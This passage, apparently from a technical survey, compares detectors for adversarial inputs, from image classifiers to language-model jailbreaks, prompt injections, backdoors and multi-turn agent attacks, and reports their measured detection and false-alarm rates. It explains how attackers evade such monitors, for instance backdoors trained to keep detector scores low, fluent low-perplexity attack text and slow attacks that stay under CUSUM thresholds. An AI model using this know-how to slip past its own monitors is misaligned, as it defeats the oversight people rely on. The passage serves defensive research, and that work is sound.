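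Each observation in the *Illusory Attacks* tasks has at most 17 numbers, whereas a camera image has thousands. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that the *Illusory Attacks* method doesn't scale to images. They instead used an image generator to produce realistic false frames, which they tested on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and a driving simulator.

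Newer defences can remove pixel noise from a frame by using the agent's recent history to reconstruct what it should be seeing. With one of these defences, an agent playing Freeway scored between 27 and 31 under older attacks, compared with 34 for an undefended agent under no attack. Realistic false frames reduced the score to 22 when they stayed close to the true scene, and to 11 when they showed an imagined course of events. In the driving simulator, an agent with the same defence scored 5 when shown imagined frames, compared with 40 for an undefended agent under no attack.

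The false frames also looked more normal to an anomaly detector, scoring about 1 compared with 3 to 9 for older attacks. This comparison favours the new attack because Sun and colleagues designed it to keep that detector's score low. Their attacker also knew the policy and all the defences, and saw the true state at every step.

According to Sun and colleagues, an attacker wants false frames to change what the scene means for the agent's decision, follow plausibly from earlier frames, and stay close to the true scene. Existing attacks achieve at most two of these well. Pixel noise achieves the last two but rarely changes the meaning. Deleting a pedestrian changes the meaning and leaves the rest of the scene true, but the sudden disappearance doesn't fit the earlier frames. A consistent sequence of false frames in which the car has already passed the crossing fits the earlier frames but departs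 increasingly from reality. An agent could therefore detect this attack with a single true frame, if that frame arrived before the collision. Jovanov and Pajic protect linear plants in the same way, using occasional authenticated sensor messages.

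## Single pictures and texts: judging one input without a history

A level sensor sends a reading every second, and conservation of mass limits how far each reading can be from the last. A photograph uploaded to a website has no earlier readings to compare it with, and no physical law predicts its contents, so a detector can only compare it with other inputs of the same kind. A missed attack can also do all its damage at once. In the tank, each false reading that passed the test added a few millimetres of error, but a single altered picture can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

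### Distance from the nearest class

Before an image classifier chooses a label, its neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class, such as cats or dogs, follow a Gaussian distribution. From the training pictures they compute the mean μ_c of each class c and one covariance Σ for all classes. The score of a new picture x with features f(x) is

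d(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a mean relative to the normal scatter. It has the same form as the chi-squared statistic rᵀΣ⁻¹r, with the class mean in place of the filter's prediction. The detector raises an alarm when a picture is far from every class mean.

The test can miss an altered picture because it scores the picture only against the nearest class. Suppose the test uses one feature with a standard deviation of 1, which averages 0 for cats and 10 for dogs. An altered cat picture with a feature of 5 is five standard deviations from both classes, so it scores 25, which is above the threshold of 3.84, and is flagged. If the alteration moves the feature to 9.5, the score is only 0.25, so the picture passes and the classifier labels the cat a dog. The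 power grid's test had the same gap, because it accepted any readings that matched some possible state.

Lee and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with a calculation. If the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities take the form that classifiers normally use for their output. Other distributions lead to the same form, so the calculation makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. In an experiment, picking the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output. This result supports the estimated means and covariance, but it provides little information about the rare, distant pictures that determine a false-alarm rate.

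The full method combines distances from several layers of the network and sets its threshold from data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, it caught 95.8% of the pictures altered by one strong attack at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector. But the attack was designed to fool the classifier and did not try to evade the detector. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such detectors in 2017 by targeting the statistic each one measured, and Tramèr and colleagues later did the same to thirteen more defences.

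### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting a suspicious picture, though it seems easier, is equivalent to working out what the picture originally showed, apart from a factor of two in distance and the computing time required.

Here ε is a distance between two pictures, such as the largest change in any pixel, and is unrelated to stealth. A detector is robust at distance ε for a given picture if it accepts and correctly labels the original, and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within ε of it. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. If the detector accepts a picture, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 for one that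 the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that picture.

Suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, and someone has altered a picture by up to 4 levels. The search covers every picture within 4 levels of the altered one. This includes the original, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds an accepted picture. That picture is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, and within that range the detector correctly labels every picture it accepts.

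Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any picture that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. It may also reject some genuine pictures.

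The construction doesn't produce a usable classifier, because checking every picture within a given distance takes far too long for a deep neural network. It also doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector whose matching classifier would be too slow to run, though Tramèr considers such a detector unlikely without a major advance. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and there is evidence that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, limits robust classifiers.

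The theorem can therefore be used to check claims. Lee and colleagues' published results imply that their detector handles at least 81% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by 20 levels. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then achieve 81% at 10 levels, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of achieved 59%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied a similarly large improvement, which none of their inventors had claimed. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks. Where robustness had been mathematically proven, the results fitted the theorem well. One classifier handled 39% of pictures correctly at 4 levels, and one detector handled 37% at 8.

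The proof requires a measure of distance under which two small changes combined are no larger than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, doesn't meet this condition. Prompt injection poses a different difficulty, because an attacker may insert a passage of any length, so there is no obvious small distance to use for ε.

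### Where image detectors stand

Recent surveys describe little change. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, conclude that defences tend to work against particular kinds of attack and that none works against all of them. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) notes that attackers can bypass many detection schemes.

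In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measured how often detectors accept altered pictures when the attacker targets the detector itself. They attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector, which ignores correlations between features, and their own detector, a second neural network called the verifier. The verifier raises an alarm if it gives a low probability to the label the classifier chose. They trained it on altered pictures designed to fool both the verifier and the classifier. The table shows the share of successful alterations that each detector accepted at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

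| Picture collection | Mahalanobis, up to 8 levels per pixel | Verifier, up to 8 levels per pixel | Verifier, limit on the overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 99.7% | 51% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector scored altered pictures as more normal than genuine ones in over 99% of comparisons. An operator could also reject pictures whose scores are too normal, much as a plant operator might notice that false alarms have stopped, but an attacker who knew about this check could adapt to it.

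The verifier was clearly better, and almost all of the improvement came from training it on attacks aimed at it. Without that training, it accepted 99.8% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures. But the training covered only attacks that limit the change in each pixel, and on two of the three collections the verifier nearly always failed against attacks that limit the overall change instead.

Tramèr's check gives no reason to doubt these results. If we add up the error rates as he does, the classifier and verifier together handle about 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at 8 levels. The best classifier in his comparison handled 79% at 4 levels, so a detector with unlimited computing time could do much better than the verifier.

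All these detectors measure how unusual a picture is, which is only loosely related to whether the classifier is wrong. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, 2024) point out that some unfamiliar pictures are harmless and some familiar-looking ones are dangerous. They recommend testing monitors on whether they catch wrong predictions, and they expect deliberate attacks to fool general-purpose monitors.

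### Surprise as a residual

A text offers more to work with than a picture, because it has an order. A language model reads it as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprise of the token that actually follows is

−log p(token | all earlier tokens).

With natural logarithms, a token's surprise is 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 9.2 if that probability was 1 in 10,000.

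Surprise resembles a residual because both compare a prediction with what arrives. If the noise is Gaussian, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the tank's filter gives to a reading equals z/2 plus a constant, where z is the chi-squared statistic, so the chi-squared test is already a test of surprise. The distribution of z in normal operation follows from the tank's model, but the surprise of harmless text has no such known distribution, because people write to AI systems in many languages and paste in poems, computer code and part numbers.

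The simplest detector averages the surprise over a whole prompt. Perplexity is e raised to this average, and a perplexity filter rejects prompts above a threshold. This was a reasonable response to early automated attacks, which appended near-gibberish to a request to make a model ignore its safety training. But a long prompt can hide such a string. If 100 ordinary tokens have an average surprise of 3 and 20 strange ones have an average of 8, the average for the whole prompt is only about 3.8. Windowed filters therefore average over a few tokens at a time.

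Neither kind works well against fluent text, because such text fits the detector's model of normal text. Newer automated attack methods also search for wording to which the model assigns high probability, which keeps the surprise low. A planted instruction in plain English may need no disguise, since ordinary emails contain instructions too.

### CUSUM within one prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, treat a prompt as a time series and look for the point where an attack begins. Their signal is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the expected surprise of the next token, calculated before that token is read. Entropy doesn't depend on which token follows, so strictly it isn't a residual. It is closer to Σ, the uncertainty of the Kalman filter's prediction, than to the residual r.

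They take the normal level and spread of the entropy from the system prompt, the fixed instructions the operator places before each user's message. They then express each later entropy as the number of spreads above normal and run a CUSUM on these values.

The test used 1,012 attack prompts from five automated methods and 1,012 harmless prompts for each of six open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts whose perplexity matched that of attacks from the three methods designed for fluency, so a plain perplexity filter could do no better than chance.

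They set each threshold to maximise F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every prompt in this test would give an F1 of 0.67, and guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Perplexity of the whole prompt (AUROC) | Best windowed filter (F1; AUROC) | Entropy CUSUM (F1; AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.74; 0.77 | 0.82; 0.88 |
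| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.74; 0.78 | 0.80; 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.77; 0.85 | 0.77; 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.77; 0.84 | 0.80; 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.83; 0.91 | 0.85; 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.80; 0.85 | 0.85; 0.91 |

The gain comes mainly from CUSUM's memory. On the smaller Llama model, replacing a one-token window with CUSUM raised F1 by 0.12 for entropy and by 0.14 for surprise. Surprise is closer to a true residual, and CUSUM scored 0.87 on it and 0.82 on entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt supplies a baseline for it.

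CUSUM also located the attacks well. On the same model, about 80% of its alarms came inside the attacker's text, none came before it, and the other 20% were on harmless prompts. Together with the F1 score, these figures imply that the detector caught about 84% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. If 4% of prompts were attacks, roughly six out of seven alarms would be false, although ordinary traffic may be easier to judge than these deliberately difficult prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report a similar pattern of alarm locations at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

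Because it raises so many false alarms, the detector is better suited to selecting prompts for a closer check. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, it passed only the suspicious ones to LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. This avoided 42% of the calls to one version of LLaMA Guard and 34% of the calls to another, and F1 was about the same as when LLaMA Guard checked every prompt.

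Alshaalan and Rodrigues state that CUSUM's classical guarantees on detection delay and false alarms do not carry over to token entropy. Those guarantees require independent observations and CUSUM's original form, which adds up log-likelihood ratios, but successive tokens depend strongly on each other, and entropy is only a rough substitute for the ratio.

The allowance also departs from control practice. Murguia and Ruths require it to exceed the normal average, but the main tests set it to zero, which is the baseline itself. This makes long harmless prompts more likely to trigger an alarm. An even lower allowance of −0.5 improved F1 on all six models, which is possible because prompts are short and the threshold was tuned on similar ones. Some of the attacks were designed to evade LLaMA Guard, but none were designed to keep the entropy steady. The tests covered only text added to the end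 of a user's message, not instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal state

Other detectors examine the language model's hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers that each layer adds to. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) measures how unusual each layer's change to this vector is at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

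For each layer, the detector subtracts the average change in clean examples from the observed change and divides each number by its normal spread. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score. This step ignores correlations among the thousands of numbers because the 200 clean examples used for calibration are far too few to estimate them. A second Mahalanobis distance then combines the scores of all 28 to 48 layers, accounting for how they normally vary together. The "prediction" here is just the average over clean examples, so it doesn't adapt to the prompt as a Kalman filter's prediction adapts to earlier readings.

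Min and colleagues set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 10% and tested three threats on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone has trained a model to produce in response to a particular trigger. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to overcome a model's safety training. The ranges below are across models.

| Threat | Share detected | False-alarm rate |
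|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 91–99% | 12.5–15.7% |
| Jailbreaks: standard role-play templates | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks: softer role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks: automatically generated text | 66–99% | 13–22% |
| Prompt injection: instructions in text | 100% | 13–19% |
| Prompt injection: malicious code in an email | 100% | 13–19% |
| Prompt injection: malicious code among other code | 43–100% | 13–19% |

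The backdoor figures include two cases that Min and colleagues leave out of their main averages. In each, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, and about 77% of triggered prompts went undetected.

The false-alarm rate exceeded its target for every threat. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clean examples, and the calibration procedure probably contributes too. It leaves out each example in turn when fitting the final distance, but not when computing the averages and spreads of the hidden states, so the clean examples look slightly more normal than new prompts will. The forecasting detector for the power grid had a similar problem with a covariance estimated from too few readings.

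The clean examples must also come from the same kind of task as the input being checked. A general set did not work for emails or code, so an assistant that handles many tasks would need several nominal models. An alarm doesn't necessarily mean manipulation, because harmful requests with no jailbreak attached set off the detector 27% of the time on one model and 92% on another.

Min and colleagues tested adaptive attacks by training three backdoors to keep the detector's score low. With the strongest such training, one backdoor succeeded undetected in 76.5% of attempts, and the other two in 16.5% and 4%. Monitoring every layer helped, because similarly trained backdoors succeeded 35% to 98.5% of the time against a version that monitored only one layer. There was no such test for jailbreaks or prompt injections, where the attacker controls only the text.

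### The presence of an injection and its influence

Known-answer detection has to wait for a model to reply. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies the model's hidden state at the end of an untrusted text, before it replies. It uses a linear classifier trained on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with inserted instructions. Across the paper's benchmarks, the classifier raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injections.

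PIShield detects whether the text contains an instruction, so it is prone to false alarms on text that legitimately contains one, such as an email asking a colleague to send a file. It also doesn't show whether the model will follow the instruction.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested how much this distinction matters. They gave 2,000 prompt injections to each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which followed 800, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, which followed 569. They measured how well five internal signals distinguished the successful injections from 1,000 harmless inputs, and the failed injections from the same inputs. Each cell gives the AUROC for Qwen, then for Gemma.

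| Signal | What it measures | Successful injections | Failed injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether an injected instruction is present | 0.64; 0.82 | 0.90; 0.98 |
| J-lens | Whether the model is ready to put attack-related ideas into words | 0.75; 0.52 | 0.85; 0.79 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just read an injection | 0.87; 0.86 | 0.81; 0.62 |
| Role confusion | Whether outside text is represented like the operator's instructions | 0.82; 0.80 | 0.63; 0.76 |
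| Attention Tracker | How far attention moves from the user's task to outside text | 0.95; 0.89 | 0.69; 0.64 |

PIShield and the J-lens did better on injections that failed, and the other three did better on those that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to refuse. A subtle one may leave a weaker trace of recognition but have more influence on the reply. A detector that mostly catches attacks the model would have refused anyway can have an excellent detection rate yet prevent little damage.

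They cite two other studies that point the same way. In one, a detector separated injected from clean prompts perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which injections would succeed was only 0.71. A detector trained to predict success reached 0.95. The other study examined 634 cases where a model had read an injection and its hidden state showed this. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

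The division between the signals is less certain than it looks in the table, because the successful and failed injections also differed in wording, length and source. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks by adding a directive to the text, in order to obtain more successes. The strengthened attacks make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes, so a signal that responds to the added directive would appear to track influence.

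The two papers also rank the detectors differently. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, Attention Tracker missed 55% of injections and raised false alarms on nearly every long text, while PIShield did well on both measures. One likely reason for the difference is that Gupta and Tembey gave PIShield the whole prompt, including the user's own request. This puts a detector designed to find instructions in data at a disadvantage, because every prompt contains an instruction. They also used different models and a single short prompt format. AUROC doesn't show how many attacks a detector would catch at a false-alarm rate as low as 0.5%.

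Zou and colleagues tested PIShield against an attacker who knew both the language model and the classifier, and the detector missed at most 2% of the injections. They suggest that text that makes a model obey may be inherently easier to detect. However, they used only 100 samples per benchmark and 100 rounds of optimisation. Tramèr found that some image detectors had also passed their inventors' adaptive tests, probably because the attacks in those tests were too weak.

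## Conversations and agent runs: adding up weak evidence over time

In a conversation, a detector can add up evidence from a series of observations, which it can't do with a single picture. But an attacker can also work gradually. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user leads a language model step by step towards a reply it would have refused to give if asked directly. An AI agent, which carries out tasks using tools such as email and file access, may collect private data in one step and send it out in a later one, although each step could be part of ordinary work.

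A filter that judges each message separately is hard to make strict enough to stop this. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another. In a harmless conversation of 20 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. To bring that down to 1%, the filter can flag only about one harmless message in 2,000. This requires a high threshold, so messages that are only slightly suspicious will usually pass.

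### A risk score for every turn

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, add up the suspicion instead. Before the language model answers a message, their detector reads the model's hidden state and condenses it into 69 numbers related to refusal and safety. A small network turns these into a risk score r between 0 and 1. The detector converts the score to log-odds and feeds them to a CUSUM:

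Λ(t) = log( r(t) / (1 − r(t)) ),
G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ).

The allowance κ is the average of Λ in harmless conversations. Suppose harmless turns typically score 0.1, so κ is −2.2. If an attacker's turns all score 0.3, their log-odds are −0.85. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 never raises an alarm, but the CUSUM grows by 1.35 each turn and passes a threshold of 5 on the fourth.

The allowance is no higher than the normal average, as in the entropy CUSUM for single prompts, so long harmless conversations are more likely to cause false alarms than short ones. This matters little in the main test set, where conversations last about five turns.

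When the CUSUM total is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream also simulates how the conversation might continue. A second network, trained to predict how the 69 numbers change, simulates eight short continuations with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. If the attack continuations increase the total much more than the harmless ones do, the detector raises an alarm early. This comparison measures how vulnerable the model has become at that point in the conversation, not what the user intends.

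Yan and colleagues measure how early an alarm comes by its lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. They count a reply as harmful if at least two of three automatic classifiers flag it. For comparison, they generated harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, so that attacks could not be identified by topic alone.

| Test set | Conversations | Attacks detected | False alarms | Average lead |
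|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 30,695 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | about 4,000 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | about 1,700 | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

On average, five filters that judge each turn separately raised their alarms after the harmful reply. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because at least one of the filters scores the model's replies and so can't raise an alarm until a harmful one appears. SafeDream's lead also depends heavily on what counts as harmful. If only one of three classifiers has to label a reply harmful, the first harmful reply comes earlier, and SafeDream's alarm on XGuard-Train comes 1.53 turns too late.

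CUSUM's contribution was to reduce false alarms. Without it, the detector caught more attacks on XGuard-Train (93.8%) and did so earlier (1.49 turns ahead), but its false-alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. Yan and colleagues don't compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate, so raising the threshold without CUSUM might have achieved part of this reduction. Most of the detector's lead came from the simulated continuations, since the lead fell to 0.53 turns without them.

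If one conversation in a hundred were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 7.9% would mean that about nine out of ten alarms were false. The tests covered only one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacks came from existing collections, so nobody had designed them to evade SafeDream.

### Adding up changes inside the model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, work with the hidden state more directly. Their monitor, DART, records the agent's hidden state h after each new message or tool result. It then measures how far the state has moved along a direction u that is typical of harmful runs:

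r(i) = (h(i+1) − h(i))ᵀu.

When the monitor adds up these movements, the intermediate states cancel, leaving (h(t+1) − h(0))ᵀu, the distance between the current and starting states along u. Unlike a CUSUM, this sum has no floor at zero and no allowance, and it retains evidence of an early message only as long as the model's state does.

The lack of an allowance caused problems at first. The obvious choice for u is the average movement in harmful runs minus the average movement in harmless ones. This separates harmful steps from harmless ones fairly well when each is judged alone, but harmless steps can still have a non-zero average along u. In a diagnostic test on one model, that average was −6 per step, so the total fell throughout every run. In all 40 harmful runs, it was highest at the first step, before the attack had begun.

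Wang and colleagues solved this by changing u. They removed the component along the average harmless movement, then the components along the directions in which harmless movements vary most. Removing the average alone was not enough, because harmless runs still wandered far enough to cause false alarms. The removed parts reflected ordinary features of a run, such as how far it had progressed, whether the latest input came from the user or a tool, and which tool it was.

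The experiments covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on two benchmarks. Every turn contributes to the harm in MT-AgentRisk, while only about a quarter of the steps do in ASEval.

| | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected with the original u | 100% | 7–40% |
| Attacks detected with the corrected u | 100% | 60–85% |
| False alarms with the corrected u | 0–28% | 0% |
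| Attack success without DART | 84% | 97% |
| Attack success with DART | 25% | 52% |

The detection figures are ranges across models, and each comes from only 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs. Even with no false alarms in 40 harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%.

When DART raises an alarm, it adds a reminder that names the suspicious step and lets the agent continue. On MT-AgentRisk it detected every attack, but a quarter of them succeeded despite the reminder. On ASEval it missed about a quarter of the attacks, and these could account for up to half of the successful ones. In a small test on a third benchmark, the reminder raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks on one of the smallest models from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues think the model followed the instruction that the reminder quoted.

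The direction u also responds more to the presence of an inserted instruction than to its harmfulness. In one check, the monitor flagged 98% of harmless instructions inserted in the same way as malicious ones. It was much weaker when the agent chose an unsafe action without an inserted instruction, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 on the more capable models.

### When there is nothing to add up

Both of these systems change the score and the way of accumulating it at the same time. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) isolates the effect of accumulation by keeping the detector fixed. The detector gives each event in an agent's run a score from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.50. For each run, Corll computed the highest single score and the highest total reached by a CUSUM whose allowance was the median score of harmless events.

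The first test used 40 harmless runs and nine concentrated attacks, in which single events already stood out. The AUROC was 0.766 for single events and 0.858 for the CUSUM on whole runs, a difference of 0.092 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.155).

This overstates the benefit of adding up scores, because judging single events and judging whole runs are different tasks. A per-event filter applied to a run raises an alarm whenever the run's highest score passes the threshold, so it is fairer to compare CUSUM with that highest score, which had an AUC of 0.828. CUSUM's advantage was 0.031, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.100, so the test doesn't show that memory helped. Corll expected this result, because memory should matter only when no single event stands out.

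The next two tests used slow attacks, in which each step had to score below 0.50. Some runs already contained a larger number of ordinary events that looked suspicious, so Corll measured how much the attack steps raised the CUSUM's highest total within a run and compared this with the effect of harmless additions.

| | Tasks with code repositories | Tasks with files, downloads and shopping |
|---|---|---|
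| CUSUM allowance | 0.4295 | 0.4285 |
| Median score of an attack step | 0.434 | 0.410 |
| Attack steps scoring 0.46 to 0.50 | 25% | none |
| Median rise in the total from an attack | 0.042 | 0 |
| Median rise from harmless additions | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| AUC | 0.708 | 0.167 |

The allowance explains the difference. A step that scores 0.49 adds about 0.06 to the total, so four of them add 0.24. A step that scores 0.41 lowers the total, or leaves it at zero if it is already there. An attack step therefore raises the total only if it scores between about 0.43 and 0.50, and then by at most 0.07. On the repository tasks, some attack steps fell in this range. On the other tasks, the detector gave nearly every action, harmful or not, a score of about 0.42. The AUC of 0.167 is worse than guessing because the harmless additions usually raised the total more than the attacks did.

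Lowering the allowance doesn't help. Corll tried values from 0.25 to 0.50 on the second group of tasks, and the attack steps never added more to the total than the harmless ones did. With an allowance of 0.25, the AUC for whole runs rose to 0.889, but only because the total grew in every long run, so the CUSUM was detecting long tasks. A zero-alarm attacker on a chemical reactor keeps the total from growing by holding the test statistic at the allowance. In Corll's second group, the detector's own scores had this effect.

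The positive result rests on only four attacks, on three different tasks, compared with six runs with harmless additions. An AUC of 0.708 means that the attack had the larger effect in 17 of the 24 pairs. If the attacks had no real effect and all the runs were independent, a result at least this good would still occur about 18% of the time. On the same runs, the highest single score did no better than chance (AUC 0.417). This is what one would expect if the evidence builds up over many scores, but Corll did not test whether the difference between the two AUCs is significant.

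More runs would not easily fix this. Only four suitable repository tasks were available, and runs of different models on the same task share too much of their structure to count as independent evidence. Corll therefore describes the work as a study of a mechanism, not a usable detector. The mechanism is simple arithmetic, though, and applies to any CUSUM whose scores for attacks and harmless events overlap this much.

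### Residuals for an agent's steps

The scores in these systems measure suspicion, while a control engineer's residual measures the gap between a prediction and an observation. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) proposes a residual of this kind, called an innovation, for systems that reason in several steps. The system represents its current understanding of a task as a vector, which serves as its prediction of the evidence it will find next. It then converts the text it retrieves into a second vector. The innovation is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is zero if they point the same way.

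The monitor squares the innovation, divides it by a normal value and averages over three steps, much like a chi-squared test with a short window. But this innovation is never negative and doesn't average zero in normal operation, so the chi-squared distribution can't be used to set the threshold. Instead, Or uses the 95th percentile from normal runs, and describes the Kalman filter only as a conceptual model.

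The test consisted of 120 runs of 30 steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several texts. From the fifth step on, the search tool returned genuine passages from a different question. This simulates a misdirected search without an adaptive attacker. The monitor detected the problem in 79% of runs, on average 7.8 steps after it began. The system recovered in only 3% of those runs, or about three.

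A version without the recovery mechanism adapted to the wrong passages, much as a Kalman filter adapts to a faulty sensor. Its innovation fell again, although it had moved far from the original question, and the monitor detected only 7% of cases. Adaptation can't fully explain the low rate. In the published algorithm, the two versions behave identically until the first alarm, so it is unclear why their detection rates differ so much.

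*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) comes closer to the control engineer's method. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts an agent's next step from the meaning of its output, the uncertainty of its words, and data about its actions, such as which tool it used and how long it took. Each of these three kinds of data has its own CUSUM, which adds up the squared prediction errors after scaling them by their normal size. The alarm depends on the largest of the three totals, so the other two don't dilute a change in one.

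Dubey studied failures such as repetition and goal drift in 2,823 agent runs. As in Corll's tests, memory helped more when there was more evidence to add up. The monitor detected more failures than a memoryless Mahalanobis test did, by 9 percentage points when the run ended within three steps of the failure and by 40 points when at least nine steps remained. In an outside collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps, and the monitor caught only 4.8% of all failures at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

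The nominal model was also specific to one agent. A monitor calibrated on one language model and applied to another did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its AUROC to 0.885. An operator would therefore need to collect new healthy runs whenever the agent changes substantially.

For some errors, Dubey found a better check that needs no calibration. If an agent reports a total, a program can recompute it from the tool results the agent received. This caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% and had a 17% false-alarm rate. When the program also confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call, it caught 96% of failures. These checks resemble the conservation of mass in the tank because the result must follow exactly from the inputs.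 They work only for tasks whose answers a program can recompute, and they would miss false tool results that agree with each other, just as checks in a power grid miss false measurements that are consistent.

### How quickly a detector could react

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) explains why deployed language models seldom provide the independent observations and stable nominal model that CUSUM's guarantees assume. Users adapt their questions to earlier answers, the sources a system searches change, and the operator updates the model. Many statistical guarantees also require exchangeable data, meaning data whose order makes no difference, and a conversation clearly isn't exchangeable.

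Xie proposes scoring every interaction and monitoring the scores for lasting changes, using methods designed for dependent data. After an alarm, the operator may have to suspend earlier guarantees and recalibrate. The position paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how well such monitoring would work.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the gap between theoretical and actual delays for a related problem, detecting when a language model has begun to make things up. No attacker causes this fault, so it should be an easier case. The delay bound, which Russo and Proutiere also used for reinforcement-learning agents, is the logarithm of the time between false alarms divided by the KL divergence per observation.

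Itkin described each token by 33 numbers, including the probability the model assigned it and how well it agreed with the source text. The estimated divergence between invented and faithful tokens was 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the lower bound on detection delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors, recurrent networks that work like a learned CUSUM, took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm. The average invented passage lasts about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm comes near the end of the passage or just after it.

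These delays cover only the cases the detectors caught, which were fewer than a third. If each missed case counts as a delay until the end of the text, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far too many for most uses, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens.

Much of the gap arises because the network compresses the 33 numbers into one score, which carries only 0.78 units of divergence per token instead of 3.5. That loss alone raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to short texts and strong correlation between successive scores, whereas the formula assumes a high threshold and independent scores. Replacing a linear score with a nonlinear one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, while adding up the nonlinear scores with a CUSUM cut it by only another 4.5.

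The bound of 1.3 tokens is approximate because it holds in the limit of very rare false alarms and relies on the estimate of 3.5, which treats the 33 numbers as independent and Gaussian. Itkin's second estimate, without the Gaussian assumption, was 2.8, which gives a bound of 1.6 tokens. The real limit is probably higher, because correlated tokens carry less new information than independent ones.

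### Stopping an agent after too many harmful events

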